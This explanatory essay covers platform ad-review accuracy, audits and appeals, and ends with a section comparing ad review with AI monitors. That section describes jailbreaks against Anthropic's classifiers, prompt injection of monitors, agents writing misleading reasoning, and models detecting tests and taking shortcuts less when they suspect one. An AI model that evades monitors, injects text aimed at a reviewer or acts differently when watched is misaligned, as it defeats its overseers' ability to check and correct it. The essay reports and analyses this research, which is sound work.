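In 2024 Japanese officials were angry about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, many of them with fake celebrity endorsements. Meta's staff expected Japan to make verification compulsory. They noticed that officials were judging the company by searching its Ad Library, so they worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and none in the final four days.

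Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. According to Stone, Meta's teams check the library because fewer scam ads there means fewer on the platform. Reuters confirms that Meta deleted the ads, and Meta also stepped up its enforcement in Japan at the time, so some people there were presumably spared a scam.

But the searches no longer showed how many scam ads were left. Suppose Japanese users are seeing 10,000 scam ads, and the officials' usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta improves its review and removes half of all scam ads, the searches will find about 250, which is also a drop of half. If Meta instead runs the same searches and deletes only the 500 ads they find, officials will see a 100% drop when the true drop is 5%. Stone's statement that fewer ads in the library means fewer on the platform would still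 be correct, but officials would not know how many fewer.

A spot check works only if the items checked are typical of the rest, and they stop being typical once the company knows which ones to fix. Staff said they aimed to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and wrote about managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. A prominent Japanese legislator publicly praised the decline in fraudulent ads. Japan didn't make verification compulsory, although Reuters doesn't establish that the cleaner search results were the reason.

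Meta later built lists of keywords that regulators in other countries might search for. It also changed the library so that its systems recheck ads whenever they appear in a new search. An auditor can get around the keyword lists by keeping the search terms secret, but can't avoid the rechecks, because the search itself can cause Meta to remove the ads the auditor is trying to count. A random sample of the ads people saw would be much harder to clean in advance, but outsiders can't draw one without the platform's help.

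These tactics also make a new law's effect harder to measure. Meta's internal "playbook" for handling regulators advises offering voluntary verification a year before an expected rule, and requiring it of "new and risky" advertisers six months later. Stone denied that Meta was trying to stall regulation. If Meta has already checked its riskiest advertisers by the time a law takes effect, comparing the months just before and after will understate the law's effect.

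### How far verification has spread

By late 2026 Google was well ahead of Meta in verifying advertisers. Google began verifying all its advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Its *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* reports that identity verification now covers more than 98% of the ads people see in the EU. Meta measures verification by revenue. Verified advertisers supplied 55% of its ad revenue in 2024 and 70% in 2025, and its goal is 90% by the end of 2026. TikTok doesn't appear to publish a comparable figure.

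Meta says the last 10% will come from low-risk businesses "like your local ice cream shop". Its annual revenue is more than $200 billion, so 10% is over $20 billion. Scam campaigns can cost as little as the fake Starmer ads described earlier, and Meta could reach its target without checking the advertisers behind them unless it recognizes those advertisers as high-risk. Its verification programme therefore depends on the same kind of prediction as its ad review.

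Financial advertisers face stricter checks in some countries because platforms can look up their licences. In 2021, Google began accepting UK financial ads only if a firm authorized by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had placed or approved them. According to the FCA, financial scam ads on Google initially fell by nearly 100% after the change. Microsoft, Meta, X and TikTok later adopted similar policies. But Reuters' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* reports that the FCA found 1,052 ads from unauthorized advertisers on Meta's platforms in one week of November 2025. Of these, 56% came from advertisers that the FCA had already reported to Meta.

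Meta's policy in Britain was voluntary, while Australian law requires platforms to check financial advertisers' licences. Ofcom describes a test in which a Reuters reporter submitted an investment ad to Meta without declaring that it was financial. Meta ran the ad in Britain but blocked it in Australia, where it asked for proof of a licence. This was only one ad, but it suggests that Meta's software could recognize undeclared financial ads and that Meta acted on this where the law required it to.

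Britain may soon have a similar requirement. Ofcom's draft rules would make large platforms confirm that financial advertisers have permission to advertise, as well as carry out the wider account checks. Ministers backed the proposals on December 1, 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026). Ofcom expects to publish its final decision by mid-2027, according to PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code* (2026).

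The United States is further behind. Campaigners are promoting a model state law, the SAFE Platforms Act, and want platforms to verify advertisers before running their ads (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has taken an early step towards a possible rule on ads that impersonate businesses or people (MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads*, 2026). Meta and the Consumer Federation of America are arguing in court over whether Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what others post, covers scam ads. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports the federation's side.

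The EU has agreed on a law that would make platforms pay for some fraud losses. Under the deal, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a bank that reimburses a fraud victim could recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Financial advertisers would also have to show the largest platforms that they are authorized. A parliamentary committee voted on the text on May 5, 2026, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026), but the Parliament and the Council still had to formally adopt the deal before it could take effect.

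Meta's staff calculated that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion, nearly as much as the highest estimate for verifying every advertiser in the world. If liability doubled the loss from a missed violator, the earlier threshold formula would lower the cutoff for a ban from 95% to about 90%. Under the EU deal, however, platforms pay only for fraud that someone has reported to them.

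## Error rates and appeals

Platforms answer most criticism of their ad review with totals they compile themselves. Google says it blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. That percentage covers only the ads Google caught, so it doesn't show how many it missed.

### What the 99% measures

Suppose a platform catches 1,000 forbidden ads, 990 of them before they run and 10 afterwards. It can report that it caught 99% of them before they ran, whether it missed 10 other ads, which would make its recall about 99%, or another 1,000, which would make its recall 50%. The platform could even raise the reported figure to 100% by no longer checking ads after launch, because it would then never find the last 10.

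On the same page of its safety report, Google says that it blocked "over 99% of policy-violating ads before they ever served", which reads like recall. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* (2026) repeats the claim in nearly the same words, and EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* presents it as a fact about all violating ads. To calculate recall, Google would need to estimate the violations it never caught, but neither of its documents gives such an estimate.

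Even taken as a share of caught ads, the figure means that up to 83 million could have run before Google stopped them. Google doesn't say which policies those ads broke. Only 602 million of the 8.3 billion caught ads, or about 7%, broke the rules most closely associated with scams. The rest include large numbers of trademark and ad-personalization violations. If all 83 million were scams, Google would have stopped only 86% of the 602 million before they ran. That is an extreme case, but the published totals don't rule it out.

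### Fewer suspensions

Google suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Suspended 200% More Advertisers (39.2M) & Removed 5.5 Billion Ads* (2025), then 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025. Google says it cut wrongful suspensions by 80% in 2025. In *We’ve significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions*, the company credits clearer policies, new uses of AI, and better review and appeal processes. Keerat Sharma, who runs ads privacy and safety at Google, also credited advertiser verification and a shift towards judging individual ads.

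Fewer mistakes can't explain much of the drop in suspensions unless a large share of the 2024 suspensions were wrong. If 5% were wrong, that was about 2 million accounts, and an 80% cut in errors would explain about 1.6 million of the 14.3 million drop. Correct suspensions would also have had to fall by nearly 13 million. For the cut in errors to explain the whole drop, about 46% of the 2024 suspensions would have had to be wrong.

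Google might suspend fewer violators for innocent reasons. According to its *Ads Safety Report 2024*, the vast majority of accounts suspended that year had never shown an ad. If a few groups that registered millions of throwaway accounts gave up, the total would drop even if Google's standards stayed the same. Google may also be rejecting ads where it once suspended accounts. TechCrunch's *Google is now targeting bad ads over bad actors* reports that in India the number of blocked ads nearly doubled while suspensions fell from 2.9 million to 1.7 million. This does less harm to honest advertisers, but a scammer who loses only an ad can try again from the same account.

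Google may also have loosened enforcement. In the table of invented counts near the start, raising the threshold from 50% to 95% cuts wrongful rejections by 93%, from 300 to 20, without any improvement in the classifier. It also lets through 520 forbidden ads instead of 200. A platform that had only raised its threshold could truthfully announce that it was wrongly rejecting far fewer ads.

To find out whether review improved, experts could re-examine a random sample of suspended accounts to measure precision and a random sample of ad views to measure prevalence. If precision rose and prevalence stayed level or fell, review probably improved, although prevalence can also fall because fewer scammers are trying. If both rose, Google probably gave up some recall. It would also help to know how Google counts wrongful suspensions, because if it counts only those overturned on appeal, the number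 would fall whenever appeals became harder to win.

### An audit of both kinds of error

Outsiders have measured both errors most thoroughly for political ads. These are easier to audit than scams because an ad from a politician's official page is political whatever happens after the click. In 2020 Facebook required political advertisers to confirm their identity and declare their ads, and its software looked for undeclared ones.

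*An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues, 2022) tracked 215,030 Facebook pages that had each run at least one political ad. From July 2020 to February 2021, the researchers visited each page's entry in the Ad Library about once a day. They had to record each ad while it was running, because the library kept old ads only if Facebook knew they were political. They collected 33.8 million ads and checked each one again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had flagged it.

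To find false positives, three of the researchers judged a random sample of 300 flagged ads from American advertisers, using Facebook's definition of a political ad. They concluded that 166, or 55%, weren't political. Seventy-three of these were for ordinary products or services, and it often wasn't clear why Facebook had flagged them. To find false negatives, the researchers used a rule that required politicians and parties to declare every ad they ran, so any undeclared ad from their pages counted as a violation, whatever its content.

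| | Flagged by Facebook | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political but undeclared | 32,487 | 116,963 |
| Not political | 40,191 | Unknown |

These counts give a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.22. The researchers couldn't agree about 69 of the 300 sampled ads, and the published precision counts them all as correct flags. Without them, only 65 of the remaining 231 flags, or 28%, were correct. The recall combines correct flags on all pages with misses on clearly political pages only. On the political pages alone, Facebook flagged 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared ads, or 4.9%.

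The audit also excludes ads that Facebook blocked before they ran, so its 22% recall measures only how well Facebook caught political ads that had already started running. Facebook said that before the election it rejected about 3.3 million ads aimed at the United States because the advertisers hadn't completed authorization. Many may have been repeat submissions, but if even a tenth were distinct political ads, including them would raise recall to about 76%.

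The choice of denominator matters just as much when comparing countries. Facebook missed 0.96% of the political ads from clearly political American pages, compared with 4.5% worldwide, because the American advertisers declared nearly all their ads themselves. Of the 11,356 ads they didn't declare, Facebook caught 3.7%, slightly less than the share it caught worldwide.

False positives can cause similar confusion. Le Pochat and colleagues cite an experiment in which Facebook mistakenly prohibited 10 of 238 test ads, or 4.2%. This is a share of submitted ads, while their 55% is a share of flagged ads, so the two figures don't conflict. As in the earlier base-rate example, a small error rate on a large number of permitted ads can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

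### Europe before and after the political ad bans

A later audit found much the same pattern, although Facebook has changed its rules and models since 2020. In *No Embargo In Sight*, Bouchaud, Faddoul and Çetin (2024) trained a language model on more than 3,000 hand-labelled ads and ran it on 30 million ads that started in 16 EU countries in early 2024. They estimated that advertisers had failed to declare 66% of political ads and that Meta caught less than 5% of those. They also checked 100 flagged ads per country by hand, resolving borderline cases in Meta's favour, and found that about 60% of the undeclared ads Meta had flagged didn't fit Meta's definition of political.

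The false-positive estimate is more reliable because people checked those ads, whereas the estimate of missed ads depends on the researchers' own classifier. If that classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 30 million ads, about 300,000 ads would be wrongly counted as missed unless the researchers corrected for the error. A related paper, *Beyond the Guidelines* (Bouchaud and Liénard, 2024), puts the share of undeclared political ads that Meta caught at 7.7%, which is still very low.

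In autumn 2025, Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU rather than comply with a new transparency law. *The Houdini Ads* (2025), by the Hungarian research institute Political Capital, reports that most political ads did disappear. Most advertisers obeyed the rule, and the classifiers had to deal with those who didn't. Audits of the remaining ads differ widely on how well Meta handled them.

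| Advertisers | Ads | Meta's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three pages promoting Hungary's justice minister | 1,257 | Classified 4% as political |
| 14 candidates from Fidesz, Hungary's ruling party | 181 | Removed 10% as political |
| 20 pages affiliated with Fidesz | 456 | Classified 31% as political, then 71% three days later |
| NEM, a pro-government Hungarian group | 183 | Classified 84% as political, many after they had reached a large audience |
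| The Hungarian page Kutyakalandok | 121 | Classified all as political |

The figures for the 14 candidates come from SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* and cover January 2026. Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site, notes that Fidesz had 106 constituency candidates, so most of them ran no successful ads. The figures for the minister's pages and the 20 affiliated pages come from *Hungary’s Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring brief by the European civil liberties group Liberties.

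Estimates of the error rate depend partly on the date of the audit. An auditor who checked the 20 affiliated pages on February 13 would have concluded that Meta missed more than two-thirds of their ads, but on February 16 the figure would have been less than a third. The earlier figure may be more relevant, because removing an ad doesn't undo its effect on people who have already seen it.

The auditors and Meta may also have applied different rules. In English, Meta's policy covers any ad by or about a candidate, but Liberties points out that the Hungarian version can be read as covering only ads meant to influence an election. Many of the ads that stayed up promoted government policies or a candidate's local work without using party slogans. Meta clearly missed these ads under the English wording, though some were permitted under the narrower Hungarian reading.

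The strangest case is Kutyakalandok, where Meta's recall was 100% but the campaign barely paused. Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues (2026) found in *The Enforcement Gap* that the page used 121 ads to promote five AI-generated videos over 50 days. Each time an ad ended, the operators ran the same video again under a new ad number, 96% of the time by the next day. Meta judged each copy separately and didn't visibly penalize the page for the pattern. Google's image-review system, described earlier, applies a verdict to similar images, which would make such repetition much harder.

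In Cyprus, researchers searched ad libraries for the names of 753 parliamentary candidates and their parties. Carolan (2026), in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*, reports that they found at least 2,457 ads that had passed Meta's checks, and that Meta removed less than 1% of them while they were active. After the researchers met with Meta, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours, compared with a previous single-day record of about four. TikTok had removed one ad in 220 days, then removed 631 in the five days after its own meeting. Both companies could evidently act on these ads once someone pointed them out, so difficulty judging the ads was probably not the main problem.

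The researchers found only one advertiser breaking Google's ban, with 15 ads, and credited Google's identity checks for the low number. That may be right, but violations on Google are also harder for outsiders to find because, according to Liberties, Google deletes terminated ads from its public archive and offers no keyword search.

A simple check of the advertiser would catch many of the ads Meta missed. University of Amsterdam researchers manually reviewed about 7,000 Dutch ads, according to Dutch News' *Meta’s own ban on political advertising “is not working”*. More than 500 came from parties or local candidates, who can be identified as political from their accounts. Meta said it was investigating and had already acted against some of the ads.

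### Permitted ads that review rejects

Meta's ban also stopped ads that were clearly not campaigning. CJR's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) reports that Meta rejected news outlets' ads for a gardening story and a piece about Notre-Dame. The French newspaper *La Croix* had earlier obtained Meta's certification as a publisher of political and social-issue ads. When the ban began, Meta's system used advertisers' identity to block certified accounts automatically, which penalized those that had followed the old rules. *La Croix* got its ads back by removing the label.

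Companies that sell women's health products have complained for longer. Deccan Herald's *Advocates say online erasure of women's health is dangerous* reports a survey of nearly 160 such businesses and charities by the Center for Intimacy Justice, an American advocacy group. Nearly 70% said Google had rejected some of their ads, and more than 60% said Meta had removed posts. According to the survey, words such as "breast" and "vagina" made removal for sexual content more likely.

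The 70% is a share of organizations, which can be high even when few ads are rejected. If a platform wrongly rejects 0.3% of permitted ads, about the rate in Tencent's trial, an organization that submits 400 ads has a 70% chance of at least one wrongful rejection. Organizations with a grievance were probably also more likely to answer the survey, and some of the rejections may have been correct under the rules. To show that review treats ads for women's health products unfairly, someone would have to submit matched ads for women's and men's products and compare the results.

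The rule itself can also cause a wrongful rejection. The Independent reported in November 2025 that Meta had blocked the small Irish company BellaMoon after reclassifying its pregnancy pillow as a medical device. A classifier that applied this category perfectly would keep rejecting the pillow. "They made us feel like pregnancy was a bad word," said BellaMoon's chief executive. The company eventually removed the word "pregnancy" from all its ads.

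### How an appeal works in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives advertisers a set process for challenging ad rejections. If a platform rejects a shop's ad for a pregnancy pillow, for example, it must notify the shop and give specific reasons by the time the rejection takes effect. The notice must include the facts behind the decision, the rule or law the platform applied, whether it used automated tools, and how the shop can appeal.

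The shop then has at least six months to file a free internal complaint. The platform can't decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. If the complaint provides sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay.

If that fails, or without trying it, the shop can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The shop pays little or nothing, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. The decision isn't binding, but the shop can still go to court.

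The time limits suit account suspensions better than individual ads. In Le Pochat and colleagues' data, half of all political ads ran for less than three days. A shop that wins after 90 days may have missed the season it was advertising for, but if its account was suspended, it still needs the account back.

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) examines 1.58 billion of these records from around the 2024 European Parliament election. Platforms write the records themselves and file one only when they act, so the database can't show whether their reasons were correct or what they missed.

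### Why a reversal rate isn't an error rate

The DSA requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. When Google announced its improvements to advertiser suspensions, the only results it gave for appeals were about speed. It now handles appeals 70% faster and resolves 99% within 24 hours. According to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*, appeals had previously taken days or weeks, so the change benefits advertisers who win. But Google didn't say how many do, and a platform could resolve appeals just as quickly by refusing them all.

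A reversal rate would be useful, but it is easy to misread. The next table uses invented numbers to compare difficult and easy appeals on a platform that rejects 10,000 ads, 1,000 of them wrongly.

| | Difficult appeals | Easy appeals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly rejected advertisers who appeal | 100 | 500 |
| Of those, how many win | 80 | 400 |
| Correctly rejected advertisers who appeal | 300 | 300 |
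| Of those, how many win | 15 | 15 |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 24% | 52% |
| Reversals as a share of rejections | 1% | 4% |
| Wrongful rejections as a share of rejections | 10% | 10% |

The platform makes the same number of wrongful rejections in both columns. It looks much worse after it makes appeals easier, even though it then treats honest advertisers better. A low reversal rate could mean that a platform makes few mistakes, that few people appeal, or that its reviewers repeat the classifier's errors.

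In their Facebook audit, Le Pochat and colleagues found that the company later reversed 1,413 takedowns, or 1.16% of all the ads it had flagged. If the 55% error rate in the American sample holds for all flagged ads, about 67,000 takedowns were wrong, and Facebook corrected only about one in 48. The researchers couldn't see how many advertisers had appealed. Many may not have, since posting a new ad is often quicker.

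Advertisers who appeal aren't typical. *La Croix*, which belongs to a large publishing group, appealed under the EU ban and got some of its ads back. A business with no marketing staff may never learn that it can appeal. If a platform retrains its classifier on successful appeals, the classifier will improve most for advertisers with the time and knowledge to appeal.

### What a rejection teaches

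Scammers can learn from a rejection even if the platform doesn't give a reason. Suppose one of 16 phrases in an ad triggers a rejection, and the notice doesn't identify it. The advertiser can submit a version with half the phrases, see whether it passes, and keep halving the list. Four test ads are enough to find the phrase. Withholding the reason therefore barely slows a scammer with spare accounts, but it may lead a small shop to give up.

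In Hungary, NEM seems to have used trial and error to work out how to evade Meta's ad review. Liberties' April 2026 brief reports that after Meta removed the group's ads, NEM repeatedly resubmitted them with minor changes to test the system's limits. Meta gave NEM the information it needed to do this and did not limit the number of attempts. NEM spent at least about €200,000, and Meta took no effective action against the account.

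A scammer can learn more from an appeal than from a rejection. If a human reviewer restores an ad, the scammer learns that its wording can pass both human and automated review, and can reuse it from other accounts. If the reviewer explains a refusal, the scammer learns how staff interpret the rule. If the platform treats every restored ad as compliant, it may also train the classifier on scam ads labeled as acceptable.

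A platform can explain its decisions to honest advertisers while limiting what evaders learn from them. It could give full reasons but count each near-identical resubmission as a further violation, so that repeatedly testing the classifier leads to suspension. It could also reserve the most detailed explanations for advertisers that have verified their identity. More narrowly, the DSA exempts platforms from giving reasons when they remove deceptive commercial content posted in high volume. But the platform decides when that exception applies, so an honest business that it mistakes for a spammer may get no explanation.

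### When users report a scam

User reports can correct false negatives much as appeals correct false positives, provided someone acts on them. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them, according to internal documents that Horwitz described. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. The reports concerned private messages, and Meta may handle reports about ads differently, so the 96% can't be used as an error rate for ad review.

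People who report a scam and see nothing happen may stop reporting, whether the scam came in a message or an ad. A platform that ignores reports could therefore record fewer complaints while the number of scams stays the same, which affects how to read Meta's claims that user reports of scam ads have fallen.

Google says it acted on more than four times as many user reports in 2025 as in 2024. It doesn't say how many it received, so the share it acted on may not have risen. During the Hungarian campaign, Political Capital reported 15 ads to Google that were substantially identical to material Meta had already removed. According to Voltsichina and colleagues, Google sent no written response and removed none of them. Fifteen similar ads are too few to estimate how Google treats reports in general. Under the DSA, people whose reports a platform rejects can use the same complaint system and outside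 dispute bodies as advertisers whose ads it removes.

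## What carries over to AI systems that monitor other AI systems

An AI monitor is an AI system that checks what another AI system writes or does. Like ad review, monitoring means looking for rare violations in a huge amount of harmless material, so some findings from ad review may apply. How well they apply depends on what the monitor checks and who, if anyone, is trying to get past it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, built at the AI company Anthropic, that filters a chatbot's answers. The researchers wrote rules about what the chatbot may and may not discuss, for example about chemical weapons. They had a language model generate examples of allowed and forbidden content, and used these to train two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the chatbot writes it and cuts it off if the predicted harm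 passes a threshold. The adversary is a person attempting a jailbreak, a way of prompting a chatbot to give forbidden information, and is in a position much like a dishonest advertiser's.

The other kind checks an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Language models now commonly review an agent's actions, the reasoning text it writes as it works, or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The monitor can then block a harmful action before it takes effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes as well as unauthorized actions among the things a monitor should detect, so the system under review may not be an adversary.

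### When the monitor sees something different

A cloaked ad passes review because the platform's crawler receives one page and the victim receives another. A chatbot filter is less exposed to this trick, since it checks the same text that the user will read. But the filter can miss a meaning that the user understands. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's paper on the successor to its Constitutional Classifiers, reports that users could ask for an answer in disguised language. The user knew what the answer meant, but a classifier that checked only the answer did not flag it. Anthropic addressed this with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

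Cloaking has a closer parallel in the tests that developers run before they release a model. If a model recognizes a test and behaves differently in it, the developer learns little about how it will behave in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. The models scored between 76 and 89 on the AUC scale used earlier for deepfake detectors, where guessing scores 50. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

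Cloaking software turns away any visitor with even a small chance of being a reviewer. A model could be just as cautious and misbehave only when it was confident that it wasn't being tested. If its scores for tests and real use follow bell curves of equal width, a model that distinguishes the two with an AUC of 0.89 could misbehave in about 28% of real conversations while doing so in only 1% of tests. But Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell tests from real use when asked, not whether they act on the difference.

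The evidence about how models act is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of cloaking. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. True and false statements of the test's purpose both changed the results a lot, but in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong, so some of them may have failed because they misunderstood the test.

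In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) found something more like cloaking. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This result comes from one line in one task, and peralice calls the work tentative. It may not be typical either, since *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between the two settings.

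To detect cloaking, researchers fetch a page as two different visitors and compare the results. A developer can similarly compare a model's behavior in tests and in real use, and it already has records of both. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use by how often the model, Beam, said it was in a test. Except in jailbreak tests, the rates were about the same. The developer acknowledges that a model can recognize a test without saying so.

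A developer can also use a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to check whether the model recognizes a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models examined. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic used internal readings to audit its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. In 43% of the audit transcripts, awareness of the test seemed to shape a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema points out that Anthropic doesn't report whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

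### Text written for the reviewer

At least one scammer hid text on a landing page to tell an AI reviewer that the ad was already approved. AI monitors are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, called prompt injection. It was a common technique among the people Sharma and colleagues paid to attack their filter, although it wasn't one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports.

With agents, the misleading text can come from outsiders or from the agent itself. For example, a seller might hide a note on a product page saying that the purchase is approved. When an agent buying supplies reads the page, the note becomes part of the agent's record, so the monitor reads it too. Or an agent might delete files and write in its reasoning that the user asked it to, and the monitor may accept the explanation without checking. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make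 bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the AI's reasoning is the main clue. More generally, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

An instruction to the reviewer in an ad is strong evidence of fraud. But an honest agent often has good reason to explain what it's doing, so a monitor that treated every explanation as suspicious would raise many false alarms.

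The developer decides what information the monitor gets. It could show one monitor only the agent's actions and another both the actions and the reasoning, then investigate when their verdicts differ. It could also check the agent's claims against records the agent can't edit, such as the user's original request. An ad platform rarely has a record like that for a new advertiser.

### New accounts and identical copies

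An advertiser who can keep buying accounts will eventually get an ad past a classifier that catches 99% of attempts. A person attacking a chatbot filter can also keep trying, so the success rate per attempt has to be extremely low. In tests of Anthropic's final 2026 system, people made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as a method that gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

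If real attackers succeeded at that rate, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 0.5% chance of finding such a method. If 1,000 people each made 1,000 attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 99%. Anyone who succeeded could then share the method, as scammers do.

A single success is also a weak basis for estimating a rate. Testers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design. If the new system were just as vulnerable, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one such vulnerability. The size of the reward also affects what testing finds. For an intermediate version of the system, people in the paid testing programme found no method that worked on all the questions, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

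The comparison with advertisers works less well when the adversary is the model. A model can't buy a new account, and a developer that runs every copy can log what they all do and stop them together. If a monitor catches 99% of forbidden actions and the developer stops every copy after the first catch, the model's first attempt has to succeed, so it has only a 1% chance of getting anything through. The scammer in the earlier example had a 63% chance because they could make 100 attempts.

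In practice, a developer can't shut down every agent whenever a monitor raises an alarm. If agents take 10 million harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.05% of them, it raises 5,000 false alarms a day. While people work out which alarms are real, other copies of the model keep running. Because the copies are identical, a disguise that works for one will probably work for the rest, as it does for near-identical ads. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it can't stop the copies that other people run.

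An AI developer can hold back a model, an option that an ad platform doesn't have with the world's advertisers. In an essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it strengthened its monitoring.

### What refusal rates say about costs

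Meta's 95% threshold for bans implied how much worse it considered a wrongful ban than a missed violator. Anthropic hasn't published a threshold that allows the same inference, but Sharma and colleagues explain how they chose theirs. They set limits on wrongful refusals, then tried many pairs of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. One limit allowed wrongful refusals to rise by at most half a percentage point on ordinary conversations with several turns.

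Their prototype, which prioritized catching jailbreaks, refused about 44% of real traffic and was too strict to release. Better methods cut the refusal rate to about 1.7% under similar rules. A version covering only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the computing needed to run the chatbot. It blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the chatbot without the filter.

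The 2026 system uses far less compute. Like Google's, it first screens everything with a check that takes little compute, then sends suspicious cases to one that takes more. The first check is a linear probe, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second.

| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
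| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final system had a refusal rate of 0.05% during a month in which Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic. On a like-for-like comparison, that is about a third lower than the 0.073% for Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuilt version of the older design. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a drop of 87%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage system without a probe, but uses about an eighth of the computation.

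Even if a filter refuses only 0.05% of queries, most of its refusals could be wrong. Suppose 10 in every million queries are attempts to get weapons information and the filter stops all of them. It refuses 500 queries per million, so 490 of those refusals, or 98%, are mistakes. An ad platform that banned advertisers with that precision would ruin thousands of honest businesses. For a chatbot, that error rate may be acceptable, because a wrongful refusal deprives someone of one answer, while a missed attempt could help someone make a weapon. As with scam ads, though, the public would bear most of the harm from a miss, which gives the company a reason to set its threshold for refusing too high.

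When a model becomes more capable, a missed violation can do more damage. By the earlier formula, the developer should then lower its threshold, which means more wrongful refusals unless the classifier improves. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the passage quoted by CyberScoop, Amodei explained that Anthropic's misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, didn't follow any security incident.

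The pause suggests that Anthropic considered misses serious, but how serious is unclear, because the quoted passage doesn't define the standard or specify how far short the classifiers fell. A pause can also benefit the company. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined Anthropic because of its reputation for responsible practices.

### When a measure becomes a target

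Once Meta knew which Ad Library searches Japanese officials were using, it deleted the scam ads those searches would find, so the results no longer showed how many were left. Sharma and colleagues ran into a similar problem with their paid testers. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of details, and the testers' reward depended on the grade. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the checklist. Some testers got very long answers that earned points for their length, and others reworded the forbidden question until it was nearly harmless. The researchers concluded that the grading was weaker than the filter.

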